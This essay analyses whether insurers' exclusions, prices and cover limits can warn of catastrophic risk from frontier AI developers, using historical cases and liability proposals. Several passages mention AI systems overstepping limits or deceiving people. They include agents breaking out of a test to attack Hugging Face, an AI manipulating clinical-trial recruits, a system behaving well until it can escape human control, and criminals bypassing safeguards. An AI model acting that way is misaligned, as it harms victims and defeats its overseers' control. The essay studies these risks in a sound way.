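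In the 1990s insurers began to exclude harm caused by electromagnetic fields from some liability policies, after studies since 1979 had suggested that children who lived near power lines were more likely to develop leukemia. Mobile phones later became another reason for these exclusions. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed power-frequency magnetic fields as possibly carcinogenic, a category for limited evidence, in 2002, and did the same for radio waves in 2011. A 2024 review commissioned by the organization found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

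After three decades, this exclusion is the best candidate for a false alarm. But an insurer can have good reason to exclude a hazard that is probably harmless. Liability policies usually pay for the customer's lawyers as well as for damages, so ten thousand weak lawsuits could cost an insurer a great deal even if it won them all. The exclusion is better evidence that insurers feared litigation than that they believed the hazard caused cancer.

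In 2008 Continental Western, an Iowa insurer, excluded carbon nanotubes from coverage. These are tiny cylinders of carbon that manufacturers add to other materials for strength. Earlier that year researchers had reported that long nanotubes caused inflammation in mice similar to that caused by asbestos fibers. Few insurers followed. Continental Western belongs to W.R. Berkley, whose AI exclusion is the broadest, and the nanotube exclusion was just as broad, covering nanotechnology in general.

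No wave of disease or lawsuits has followed, but it is too early to call the nanotube exclusion a mistake. Mesothelioma, the cancer most closely linked to asbestos, usually appears decades after exposure. If nanotubes caused it in people who worked with them in 2008, most cases would appear between about 2028 and 2058. The World Health Organization's cancer agency has classed one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic and found too little evidence to judge the others.

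### Terrorism and mortgage securities

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in standard commercial policies and did not charge for it. The attacks caused about $80 billion of damage, of which insurers paid $32.5 billion, then the largest insured loss in history. Trout writes that insurers "entirely failed to foresee" this risk.

American insurers had had chances to foresee the September 11 attacks. Trout notes that earlier attacks in the United States and elsewhere had caused losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars, without much reaction from American insurers. One was the 1993 truck bombing of the World Trade Center. British insurers, by contrast, announced that they would stop covering terrorism in commercial policies after the Irish Republican Army bombed the City of London in April 1992, and in 1993 the government agreed to back a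 new reinsurance pool. American insurers could read about this in the trade press, but nobody had priced in an attack dozens of times as costly as any before it.

After the September 11 attacks, insurers went to the other extreme, excluding terrorism or charging far more to cover it. By 2002 the public already knew about the risk, so these changes gave no early warning. No later attack in the United States has caused insured losses anywhere near as large.

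The insurance group AIG made a different kind of mistake when its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps on about $80 billion of securities backed largely by home mortgages. Under these contracts, it promised to pay if the securities lost value through default. It reportedly charged around 0.12 percent of the covered amount a year for the parts that seemed safest. Even with nothing set aside for expenses or profit, that fee would cover expected losses only if the chance of a total loss was no more than about 1 in 830 a year. In August 2007 the head of the subsidiary told investors that he could not imagine a reasonable scenario in which it would lose a dollar on these contracts.

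In September 2008 the Federal Reserve had to lend AIG $85 billion. AIG's contracts covering mortgage securities required it to hand over collateral when the securities fell in value or its own credit rating dropped, and these demands caused trouble before unpaid mortgages did. AIG's models had estimated defaults but had not properly accounted for the demands for collateral.

AIG, a leading seller of swaps that protected against losses on subprime mortgage securities, had stopped selling new ones by early 2006 because its staff worried that lenders were lowering their standards. This was more than two years before AIG collapsed. But it kept the swaps it had already sold, and it did not announce the decision at the time, so outsiders saw only the low prices.

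AIG's credit default swaps were not legally insurance, and the rules that make insurers hold reserves did not apply to them. AIG's record is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary underwriters than the asbestos or terrorism cases. It is still relevant because AIG, like an insurer, took fixed payments for promising to cover losses. It had money at stake and better information than the public, but it got the price badly wrong.

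### Cyber insurance as an industry

Trout considers the cyber insurance industry's results fairly good, although insurers may struggle to tell careful customers from careless ones. In 2017 the malicious programs WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world, causing insured losses of about $60 million and $3 billion respectively. The loss ratio for American cyber insurance that year was 32.4 percent, lower than in earlier years, and premiums stayed stable until 2019. Among insurers writing the largest and most complex cyber policies, only about 5 percent paid out more than they collected between 2015 and 2017. Trout concludes that insurers had accounted for such events in their premiums.

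The figure is also low partly because much of the insured loss from NotPetya fell on ordinary property policies, not on cyber insurance. The drug company Merck, for example, claimed $1.4 billion from its property insurers, who argued that their war exclusion applied because Western governments had blamed the Russian military. The insurers lost in court and settled in January 2024. American cyber insurance brought in only about $2 billion in premiums in 2017, so $3 billion of claims on it would have pushed the loss ratio well above 100 percent. Cyber insurers looked accurate partly because property insurers had unintentionally covered much of the damage.

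A loss ratio of 32.4 percent does not clearly show that insurers priced the risk accurately. By Trout's rule of thumb, a ratio below 40 percent suggests that insurers are charging too much, though even a good insurer would need many years of low claims to cover a disaster that comes once in twenty years. Trout also notes that the insurers relied on exclusions and reduced limits for catastrophes.

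Claims for ransomware, which criminals use to lock a company's data and demand payment, then surged, and premiums rose sharply. Trout argues that this was a side effect of the pandemic, since companies had moved their staff to remote work in a hurry and criminals exploited people's fear and confusion. He adds that loss ratios and premiums have since returned to their earlier levels. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the unexpected surge to 2019 and 2020. If it began in 2019, the pandemic could have made it worse but could not have started it. The later return to normal fits Trout's explanation, but it could also have happened because insurers began to insist on better security.

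The timing matters more than the cause for anyone hoping to use prices as a warning. Cyber premiums were stable in the years just before the surge and rose sharply once the claims arrived.

### Risks that insurers had recognized

Trout explains this uneven record by arguing that insurers price a risk competently once they have recognized it, even if they are unsure how likely or severe it is, but fail when it has never occurred to them. He puts major cyberattacks, nuclear accidents and deaths from pandemics in the first group, and the attacks of September 2001 and the effects of COVID-19 on business interruption and cyber insurance in the second. He adds that governments, markets and other businesses were just as surprised by the events in the second group.

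The idea fits life insurers very well and helps explain why the same pandemic hurt the insurers that had not planned for one. But one can call nearly any surprise "unrecognized" by describing it narrowly enough after the event. Insurers had recognized the risk of a pandemic by 2006, but not the risk of months of lockdown. They knew about terrorism in 1993 but did not expect hijacked airliners to destroy two skyscrapers.

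A fairer test is whether insurers had named the risk in a policy, exclusion or model before the loss. By that test, terrorism in American policies counts as unrecognized, as Trout says. The pandemic's effect on business interruption counts as recognized, because the two main drafting organizations had named pandemics or avian flu in 2006, although not every insurer used their clauses. Ransomware also counts as recognized, because cyber insurers were already selling cover for it when attacks surged. So does AIG's loss, which Trout does not discuss, because AIG's swaps specifically covered default on mortgage securities.

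Recognizing a risk greatly helps insurers price it well but doesn't guarantee that they will. AIG knew that mortgages could default but misjudged how many would lose value together and how quickly it would need cash. Cyber insurers knew about ransomware but didn't foresee how fast criminals would adopt it. Both misjudged how many losses would arrive at once, which is also the main uncertainty about a widely used AI model. Nuclear insurers, whose premiums Trout counts as a success, have never faced many claims at once from American reactors.

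People in the insurance market now discuss biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems by name as risks from frontier AI. Insurers are therefore less likely to overlook these risks completely, but they may still have no idea how much the resulting losses would cost.

### What alarm and silence are worth

The cases in the table are a biased sample. People remember that life insurers refused asbestos workers because asbestos became a catastrophe. Insurers write many exclusions, and hardly anyone remembers the ones for hazards that never hurt anybody. The same bias makes insurers' misses prominent, because people remember huge unexpected losses but not the hazards that insurers covered and that stayed harmless.

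Insurers' warnings can seem much more accurate than they were if historians forget the false alarms. Suppose 200 new hazards appear over several decades and 10 of them lead to disasters. Insurers excluded 6 of those 10 from coverage in advance, along with 38 of the 190 that proved harmless. A historian who remembers all 6 hits but only 3 of the false alarms would conclude that two-thirds of insurers' warnings come true. The correct figure is 6 out of 44, or about 14 percent.

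Even so, the exclusions in this example are informative. Insurers excluded 60 percent of the hazards that led to disaster and 20 percent of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 3, so an exclusion raises the chance of disaster from 5 percent to 14 percent. The chance falls to 2.6 percent for hazards that insurers did not exclude, since 4 of those 156 led to disaster. If insurers had excluded only 3 of the 10 hazards that led to disaster, it would fall to just 4.4 percent. Nobody has counted real hazards in this way, and a handful of famous cases can't be used to estimate these rates.

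How often the warnings proved right also depends on when they are counted. In 2019 the virus exclusion would have looked like a false alarm, and in 1930 the asbestos warning might have too. Only the Year 2000 exclusions came with a date. The two clearest successes were the virus exclusion, which came 14 years before the pandemic, and the asbestos warning, which came more than 50 years before the lawsuits.

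The cases suggest which alarms deserve more weight. Life insurers' refusal to cover asbestos workers was informative because they gave up premiums by refusing and still accepted some people from other dusty trades. The Year 2000 and virus exclusions came from standard clauses about dangers already in the news, so they should have changed an informed observer's view very little. An alarm from a single insurer, such as Continental Western's, shows that the insurer was worried but that most competitors with access to the same studies were not.

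If an insurer has named a hazard, charges for it and holds capital against it, as life insurers do with pandemics, its willingness to keep selling cover is mild evidence that the expected losses are bearable. But when a policy covers a hazard only because nobody thought to mention it, the lack of an exclusion or a higher price is almost no evidence that the risk is low. American terrorism cover in 2000 was of this kind, and so is much of the AI cover in general liability policies whose insurers do not model or price AI risks.

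## Why frontier developers cannot buy enough cover

In an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times also ran, brokers said frontier developers carry the usual policies of a large company, such as general liability and cyber insurance. People in the AI and insurance industries told the paper that claims could exceed those policies' limits. This shortage of cover is a warning if insurers are holding back because they think the developers are dangerous, but not if their reasons would apply to any young industry with very large possible losses.

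### The cover that exists

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though its sources disagreed about the amount, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). Semafor names Aon as the insurer, but Aon is a broker, so other companies must be carrying the risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, summarizing the same report, says OpenAI was considering insuring itself by paying claims from the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. The $300 million was about 0.5 percent of that sum.

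Both accounts compare the $300 million with the lawsuits OpenAI already faced, which could cost it billions. This may make insurers look more reluctant than they are, because they don't normally sell cover for claims that have already been made. The amount of cover a developer can buy against future claims is more useful as a warning.

| Amount | What it is | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million to $50 million | Highest limits per customer on specialist AI policies | CSIS |
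| $50 million | Munich Re's highest limit for errors by AI models | A company spokesman, in Hindustan Times |
| Up to $300 million | OpenAI's cover for new AI risks in October 2025 | Sources of the Financial Times, who disagreed |
| A few hundred million dollars | What a few surplus lines insurers might sell against an AI catastrophe | Trout, from conversations with insurers |
| Billions of dollars | What the biggest developers would buy if anyone sold it | The head of Testudo, in Hindustan Times |
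| Tens or hundreds of billions of dollars | Legal liabilities that the biggest developers may be building up | Specialist AI insurers, in Hindustan Times |

The largest figures come from people who sell AI insurance and gain if customers believe they need more. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, said cover for billions of dollars of such liabilities "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". His company left generative AI developers out of its first product. But Nick Studer of Marsh, who represents buyers, also told the Journal that there was too little capacity (the amount insurers are willing to put at risk) for the AI boom, though he said this was changing.

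Developers may have reasons to buy a policy that would pay only a small part of a serious loss. The Journal reports that insurers sell specialty policies to the major AI companies partly to reassure regulators and investors, because a policy shows that an outsider has examined the risk and accepted part of it. Insurers often set the terms by simulating how often a system makes mistakes. These simulations miss very rare disasters, so a $50 million policy is weak evidence that the risk of catastrophe is low.

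### Anthropic's warning to investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before first selling shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", would lack the "capacity or expertise" to provide matching cover. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* and National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quote this warning. Anthropic also called the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving" and said it might be unable to get some cover "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all".

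Anthropic's warning about insurance is one of many in its S-1 filing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports about 94 pages of risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the technology itself. Companies going public commonly publish long lists of risks, according to Jay Ritter, who studies such offerings at the University of Florida and spoke to CBS News. They do so partly because investors can sue over a risk that a company left out. Anthropic's lawyers would therefore probably have included a sentence about insurance whether insurers had refused cover, offered it at a price the company disliked, or never been asked.

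Investors can also sue over a false statement, so Anthropic could hardly have written this warning if it held $20 billion of cover for AI catastrophes. The warning is good evidence that Anthropic lacks such cover, but poor evidence of why. The words "capacity" and "expertise" suggest that the reasons involve insurers' money and knowledge, but this is a customer's opinion of its suppliers. National Law Review and Bloomberg Law both examined the insurance passages, and neither mentions a coverage limit, a named insurer or a refusal to insure.

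Anthropic wrote in its summary of risks that its "contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient", according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Contracts can cap what a developer owes its customers, and CSIS argues that such caps push losses onto the businesses that use AI. But the caps don't apply to people who have no contract with the developer. If someone used a model to attack a hospital that had never bought anything from the developer, the hospital's patients could sue for more than any cap, and their compensation would have to come from insurance or the developer's own money.

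Anthropic amended its S-1 on November 2, mainly to add third-quarter results and long-term commitments that it had left blank, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 but had not settled on a date for selling shares. A company has to publish such a draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors, so a sale by OpenAI would give outsiders a second description of a frontier developer's insurance to compare with Anthropic's.

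### The Berliner criteria

The standard test of whether a risk is insurable is a set of nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, a reinsurance expert, set out in 1982. Insurers usually decline a risk that fails several of them, or cover only a small part of it. In 2025 the Geneva Association, a research body funded by insurers, applied the criteria to generative AI. According to CSIS, generative AI failed three outright: maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry, which means that the customer knows much more than the insurer. The result for the other six is less certain, because CSIS says in one place that five of them were under strain and in another that all six were at risk.

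The Geneva Association considered generative AI in general, including shop website chatbots. The table below applies the same criteria only to a frontier developer's liability for a catastrophe. The judgments in the last column are rough and based on the evidence in this and earlier sections.

| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Developer's liability for a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses are accidental and mostly independent | Doubtful, because one flaw could harm many people at once |
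| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could survive the worst case | Fails, unless the policy has a low limit |
| Average loss | A typical loss is moderate | Unknown |
| Loss frequency | Enough cases to estimate a rate | Fails, because no such catastrophe has happened |
| Information asymmetry | Moral hazard and adverse selection are manageable | Fails, unless the developer opens itself to inspection |
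| Premium | It covers the insurer's costs and the customer can afford it | Possibly met for small limits |
| Cover limits | The customer finds them worth buying | Fails for a developer that wants billions |
| Public policy | Cover does not offend society's values | Open to dispute, if cover makes a developer less careful |
| Legal restrictions | The law allows the cover | Mostly met, though some states forbid insurance for punitive damages |

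A risk can fail this test even if it is unlikely to cause harm. CSIS's remedy for the failure on loss frequency is a federal database of AI incidents, so the problem it sees is a lack of records, not a high number of losses. An asteroid striking a city would also fail on maximum loss and frequency, but few people would infer that one was coming. The criteria are useful for separating obstacles that an outsider would otherwise lump together as a refusal.

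### Six explanations for the missing cover

A prudent insurer will risk only a small part of its capital on one customer, which limits the cover a developer can buy even though reinsurers alone have more than $700 billion worldwide. If an insurer with $20 billion refuses to lose more than 1 percent of it on a single policyholder, it can offer $200 million. A developer that wanted $5 billion of cover would need 25 such insurers, and one that wanted $100 billion would need 500, far more than exist. Shortage of capital explains why nobody sells $100 billion of cover. It doesn't explain why specialist policies stop at $50 million, since Merck had enough property insurance to claim $1.4 billion after the NotPetya cyberattack.

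A developer's insurer may already cover thousands of businesses that use the developer's model, so its losses on these policies would be correlated. Suppose a flaw in the model would lead to $500 million of claims from those businesses. If the insurer also sells the developer a $50 million policy, it will owe $550 million after the same event. An insurer could reasonably decline the developer for this reason even if it thought the flaw was very unlikely. If this is the main obstacle, insurers that add AI exclusions to ordinary business policies should become more willing to cover developers, because they would no longer face claims from developers and those businesses at once.

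Insurers charge more and offer less cover when they have no loss data, but they have sometimes still offered large amounts. In 1956, with no loss history for reactors, they offered $60 million of cover, or roughly $700 million in today's money. AI insurers could be more cautious because the technology changes faster. Accident records from old reactors help predict the risk from next year's reactors, whereas an AI developer may replace its main model several times during one policy. Some AI policies deal with this by covering only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law.

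**Information hidden from the insurer.** An insurer knows only what a developer chooses to tell it about the results of its safety tests and how well it guards its models. CSIS considers this the most basic of the three failures and expects that fixing it would make every other problem easier. That is plausible for a business that uses a chatbot, but an insurer that knew everything a developer knew would still lack the money to cover a $100 billion catastrophe. Bloomberg Law also reports that some policies exclude "black-box" systems, meaning ones that the customer can't explain. Anthropic concedes in its filing that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior", so such an exclusion could remove most of what a frontier developer needs to insure.

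**A high estimated probability.** Of the six explanations, this one would be a direct warning. Insurers who thought a large claim was likely would normally charge a high price rather than refuse cover. An insurer that aims for a loss ratio of 50 percent and sees a 20 percent yearly chance of paying the full limit would charge 40 percent of the limit. At a 50 percent chance it would have to charge the whole limit, and no customer would pay $300 million for at most $300 million of cover that year. Refusals for this reason alone would mean that insurers thought the yearly chance of a claim was close to 50 percent.

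Underwriters may well expect a developer to exhaust a small policy within a few years, for reasons that have nothing to do with catastrophes such as biological weapons attacks. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone would have used up a $300 million policy five times over. The Decoder reports that insurers fear "nuclear verdicts", the trade's name for enormous damage awards. The Journal cites a Moody's Analytics report on Section 230, the 1996 federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. AI companies may get less help from it, because their systems contribute to the content.

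Demand for cover is weak because a very rich company has little reason to insure a small loss, and a company facing ruin has little reason to insure the part of a loss it could never pay. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion. It could bear a $300 million loss itself, whereas $300 million of cover would cost it $24 million a year and return $12 million on average, at the prices used earlier.

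Suppose a developer able to pay $200 billion causes $1 trillion of damage. Without insurance, it pays $200 billion and fails. With $500 billion of insurance, it still pays its own $200 billion and fails, so the cover helps only the victims. The shareholders save nothing unless the cover exceeds $800 billion. Economists call a company in this position judgment-proof, and it would not choose to buy less cover than that unless it cared about the victims or somebody required it to.

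Demand should be strongest between these extremes, for losses of perhaps $5 billion to $100 billion, which would seriously hurt a developer but which it could survive. This fits Lewin-Smith's claim that the biggest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover and have the money to pay for it. The upper limit is uncertain. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year, so not all of its cash is spare. But the company was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price and might sell more shares to pay damages, though the share price would probably collapse after a catastrophe.

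### What the evidence supports so far

The public record is consistent with a market in which insurers sell small amounts of cover at high prices and nobody can provide a large amount. Limited capital, correlated losses, missing data and hidden information would each help to produce that market even if frontier AI were fairly safe. The shortage of cover above a few billion dollars is therefore close to useless as a warning, because it would almost certainly exist whether or not frontier AI posed a catastrophic risk.

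The shortage of cover between $50 million and a few billion dollars is more puzzling and could be informative. Insurers have enough capital to sell more in that range, and the developers have the money to buy it. The simplest explanation is that insurers fear ordinary lawsuits, since they can already see those claims. The reports about OpenAI's cover and Anthropic's quoted warnings don't show whether any insurer held back because it estimated a high chance of mass deaths or of a model escaping control, and insurers seldom explain why they decline.

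### Observations that would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be price quotes for the same developer at several levels of loss. For example, an insurer could quote for three layers of cover of $100 million each, starting at zero, $1 billion and $10 billion of losses. The table shows what it might charge in two cases if it wanted a 5 percent yearly return on the money at risk and had no other costs. In the first case, the insurer mainly expects lawsuits, and the yearly chances that a loss uses up the three layers are 10, 1 and 0.1 percent. In the second, it expects fewer losses but thinks most of them would be enormous, so the chances are 4, 3 and 2.5 percent.

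| Layer of $100 million | Price if the insurer fears lawsuits | Price if the insurer fears catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Starting at zero | 15 percent of the limit | 9 percent |
| Above $1 billion | 6 percent | 8 percent |
| Above $10 billion | 5.1 percent | 7.5 percent |

The insurer that fears catastrophe charges less than the other insurer for the bottom layer and about 50% more for the top one. An outsider who saw only the bottom price would therefore think the wrong insurer was more worried about disaster. How steeply prices fall from the bottom layer to the top is harder to confuse with the cost of capital than any single price is, because that cost adds the same 5 points to all three layers' prices.

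Asking insurers to quote for thin layers also helps show whether capital is the obstacle. An insurer that sells $100 million of cover for losses above $10 billion can lose no more than $100 million, which even a medium-sized insurer could afford. If insurers will sell any one of the layers but not all of them together, they are short of capital. If nobody will sell the thin top layer at any price, the cause must be something else. The developer and its broker would know which is true, but outsiders would learn it only if one of them disclosed it.

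A second signal would be insurers covering one developer and refusing its rival. Shortages of capital and data affect all developers about equally, so a difference between two of them suggests that the insurer learned something about the companies, though it could also arise by accident. An insurer willing to risk $200 million on frontier AI may commit it all to the first developer that applies and turn away a safer one a month later. The rival may have more lawsuits pending, or may not have applied. The comparison would be fairer if several insurers made the same choice and each could have covered both developers.

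Inspection offers a natural version of this test. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, as the blogger thezvi notes in a close reading of the S-1. If hidden information is the main obstacle, and insurers can see what the evaluators find, a developer that admits evaluators should get higher limits or better prices than one that doesn't. If its terms stay the same, either the insurers don't trust the evaluators or their reluctance has another cause. The most alarming result would be worse terms after the evaluators arrived, because the insurers would be reacting to facts the public hadn't seen.

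Insurers' response to a government backstop would also help show why they limit cover for frontier developers. The backstop would remove most of the difficulty with capital and correlated losses by capping each insurer's share of a catastrophe at a known amount. Insurers that still refused to cover losses below the cap would have to be worried about missing data, hidden information, lawsuits or a high probability of loss. The Journal reports that some industry officials have asked for a federal backstop, but until one is offered, nobody can see how insurers would respond.

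The last observation would be insurers withdrawing cover they had already granted. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. An insurer covering OpenAI at the time would have had the same capital the day after the attack as the day before, and slightly more data. If it then withdrew its cover, the most likely reason would be that it had raised its estimate of the danger. It might also have known more than the public, because liability policies usually require customers to report incidents promptly and cooperate with the insurer's investigation.

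This signal is weaker because it can come late. An insurer usually has to keep a policy in force until the year is over, so it might cut OpenAI's cover months after the attack became public. How insurers treated other developers would then be as informative as how they treated OpenAI. If they cut cover for OpenAI alone, that would suggest they had found something wrong at the company. Cuts for every developer would suggest that insurers had changed their minds about the technology or wanted to save capital, as they did when they raised O'Hare's premiums after September 11. The Journal opened its October article with the summer's safety incidents, including agents that had hacked into websites, but it did not report that any insurer had reduced a developer's cover because of them.

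## Whether insurable losses tell us anything about catastrophe

Insurers seem willing to cover frontier developers for a few hundred million dollars at most, so even if outsiders could see the prices, they would learn only about losses much smaller than the catastrophes they fear. Larger policies would only partly solve this, because an insurer that can go bankrupt has less reason to account for losses bigger than it could pay.

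Suppose a law required a developer to carry $100 billion of liability cover, and an insurer with $20 billion of capital sold it the whole policy. If there is a 1 percent chance each year of a loss that uses up the policy, the expected damage is $1 billion a year. But the insurer can lose only its own $20 billion, so its expected loss is $200 million. It can charge for that amount and undercut a competitor that intends to pay in full. An outsider who assumed the insurer would pay in full would infer from that price a yearly chance of 0.2 percent, a fifth of the true figure. *Secondary Risk Markets*, a blog post about insuring rare disasters, raises the concern that insurers may reason that "we'll be bankrupt anyway".

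Regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to pay their claims, so they would probably forbid this policy. The insurer would have to sell one with a lower limit, and its price would not reflect damage above that limit.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues that lawmakers should make AI developers buy liability insurance because an insurer, unlike a paid auditor, loses money when it misjudges a developer. But he concedes that an insurer has no more at stake than an auditor when it comes to extreme, very unlikely catastrophes.

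An insurer would still lose the full limit of its policy in a catastrophe, so the chance of catastrophe does affect the premium, but usually too little for anyone to notice. In the earlier example, an insurer charged $24 million for $300 million of cover because it saw a 4 percent yearly chance of a full-limit loss. If it also saw a separate 0.1 percent yearly chance of a catastrophe, it would add only $0.6 million to the price. Two underwriters' prices could easily differ by more than that because they disagree about the risk of copyright lawsuits.

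### Whether small and large losses have the same causes

Weil replies that insurers can make catastrophes less likely without pricing them. Better security against model theft, stronger containment during testing and use, and closer monitoring of AI agents all reduce insurable losses, and he argues that largely the same measures reduce the risk of catastrophe. His example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which involved weakened safeguards and a breach of containment, as the gravest scenarios would.

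This is mainly an argument about incentives. If insurers charge less for strong containment, a developer may improve its containment, and that could prevent a disaster the insurer never considered. For outsiders to use the price as a warning, though, the failures that lead to insured claims must also be the ones that lead to catastrophe. Insurers must be able to see those failures, and the failures must affect the premium enough to be distinguished from everything else that affects it. The ratio of small losses to large ones must also stay fairly stable, or last year's relationship between price and danger will mislead people this year.

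Fire insurance meets these conditions fairly well. Weil describes how fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, because they paid when faulty electrical equipment burned buildings down. A badly insulated wire can scorch one wall or destroy a whole block, depending on what is nearby and how soon someone notices, so inspectors who learned why small fires started were also learning about large ones.

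Oil refining shows how the argument can fail. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Injury rates at BP's American refineries had been improving, and an independent panel later found that the company had mistaken this for evidence that it was managing the risk of major accidents well. Precautions against falls and cuts do little to stop workers from overfilling a tower with flammable liquid, which is how the disaster began. An insurer that based BP's premium on its workers' injury claims would have made the same mistake.

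AI companies face losses of both kinds. The judgments in this table are rough.

| Loss | Could the same failure lead to catastrophe? | Would it affect a liability premium? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents escape a test and attack another company | Yes, through weak containment and monitoring | Yes, if the victim claims |
| A criminal bypasses a model's safeguards and runs a scam | Yes, if the same trick yields help with a weapon | Only if courts hold the developer liable |
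| Thieves copy a model | Yes, because they can remove its safeguards | Only if others sue over what the thieves do |
| A chatbot invents a refund policy | Hardly | Yes |
| Authors sue over training data | No | Yes, heavily |

Routine insurance claims over chatbot errors are a poor guide to the risk that someone will use a model to make a biological weapon. A developer can reduce errors such as invented refund policies by making its model more accurate, but this also makes the model more useful to a weapon-maker, so claims could fall while the danger rises.

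Scams have more in common with weapons, because a criminal would have to get past the model's safeguards in both cases. But scams may not lead to many claims. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that American courts would mostly judge AI developers by the standard of negligence. A developer that did the usual safety training and testing would probably not owe anything if someone bypassed the safeguards and ran a massive internet scam, so its insurer would have little reason to care how easily people could bypass them. Weil wants courts to apply strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it took reasonable care, as they already do with dynamite and pet tigers. Premiums would then reflect more of the relevant losses.

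Unrelated lawsuits can also make it harder to infer containment risk from an insurance premium. Suppose weak containment gives a developer a 6 percent yearly chance of using up its policy, and strong containment 1 percent. Copyright and chatbot claims add between 5 and 15 percentage points, regardless of containment. A developer with weak containment and few lawsuits then has a total of 11 percent, and one with strong containment and many lawsuits has 16 percent. An outsider comparing their premiums would wrongly think the second developer was more dangerous. If insurers quoted a separate price for damage by agents that escape control, the outsider could see the difference between 6 and 1 percent.

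Even a separate price could become misleading as models improve. An agent that escapes a test environment this year may damage a few websites, but the same lapse next year could let a more capable agent do far more damage. Trout and colleagues say that agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability, and observe that the worst incidents went from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death cases in 2025.

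The argument fails if a dangerous system causes no small losses first. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, has trouble recruiting patients honestly, and manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer serious side effects and sue, which exposes the problem while it is still limited. A system that understood its situation better might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control, and its developer would have an excellent claims record until then.

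### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's proposal for extreme risks also depends on limited harms and catastrophes having shared causes. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could easily have led to catastrophe, even if nobody at the developer was malicious or reckless. Punitive damages go beyond the victim's own loss, so the developer would pay for the risk of catastrophe while it still had the money.

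The amount depends on how often near misses occur:

damages per near miss = harm from the catastrophe ÷ number of near misses for each catastrophe

Suppose a developer has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, an expected cost of $1 billion a year. If there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, a near miss would happen about once a year, and the court should charge the developer $1 billion each time. If there are only 10, a near miss would happen once every hundred years, and the court would have to charge $100 billion. Weil accepts that the method would probably fail to deter the most extreme risks if near misses were that rare.

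An insurer that covered these punitive damages would have to forecast them, so its premium would include an estimate of catastrophic risk, based on what it expected courts to decide. This would come closer than anything else discussed here to including the most extreme losses in the price of an ordinary policy. In states that forbid insurance for punitive damages, insurers would have no reason to make the forecast, so outsiders would see an estimate only after a court had ruled on a near miss.

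Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could estimate catastrophic risk well when setting punitive damages. He expects their estimates to vary widely and ignore much of the available information, and he thinks developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than good safeguards. Using punitive damages this way would also be new and might violate the constitutional right to due process.

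Developers might also prevent near misses without doing much about catastrophes. Weil agrees that this could happen, and he would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective further precautions against the small harm would also reduce the extreme risk. A court would therefore have to decide in each case whether the small harm and the extreme risk had the same causes.

In *Foom Liability*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler rule for AI systems that rapidly improve themselves. Owners would be strictly liable and would owe more the closer an incident came to disaster. His formula adds a fixed sum to the harm, then multiplies the total by a fixed factor for each of eight warning signs that contributed, such as self-improvement, intentional deception or careless monitoring by the owner. With a fixed sum of $1 million, a factor of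 2 and five signs, an incident that did $10 million of harm would cost the owner $352 million ($11 million × 2⁵). The court would not have to estimate probabilities. But the factor is a guess, so an award would reflect how many signs were present, not how likely a catastrophe had been.

### Payments shared by all developers

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) suggests that when one developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the others should pay the rest. Retrospective premiums in American nuclear insurance work similarly, but Friedman bases the proposal on the state associations that pay policyholders when an insurer fails.

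If five developers could each pay $200 billion, the money available to victims would rise from $200 billion to $1 trillion, and each developer would have a reason to care about its rivals' accidents. The real sum would probably be smaller, because investors would sell shares in every AI company after a disaster. It would also fall far short of the losses in the worst cases. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

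He would divide the bill by a formula that approximates each company's riskiness from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Outsiders already know some of these figures, and the figures measure a developer's size better than its care. Trout makes the same complaint about the fees the government once charged nuclear plants for indemnity. The government multiplied a reactor's maximum power by a fixed number, so an owner could lower the fee by building a smaller reactor but not by running it more safely.

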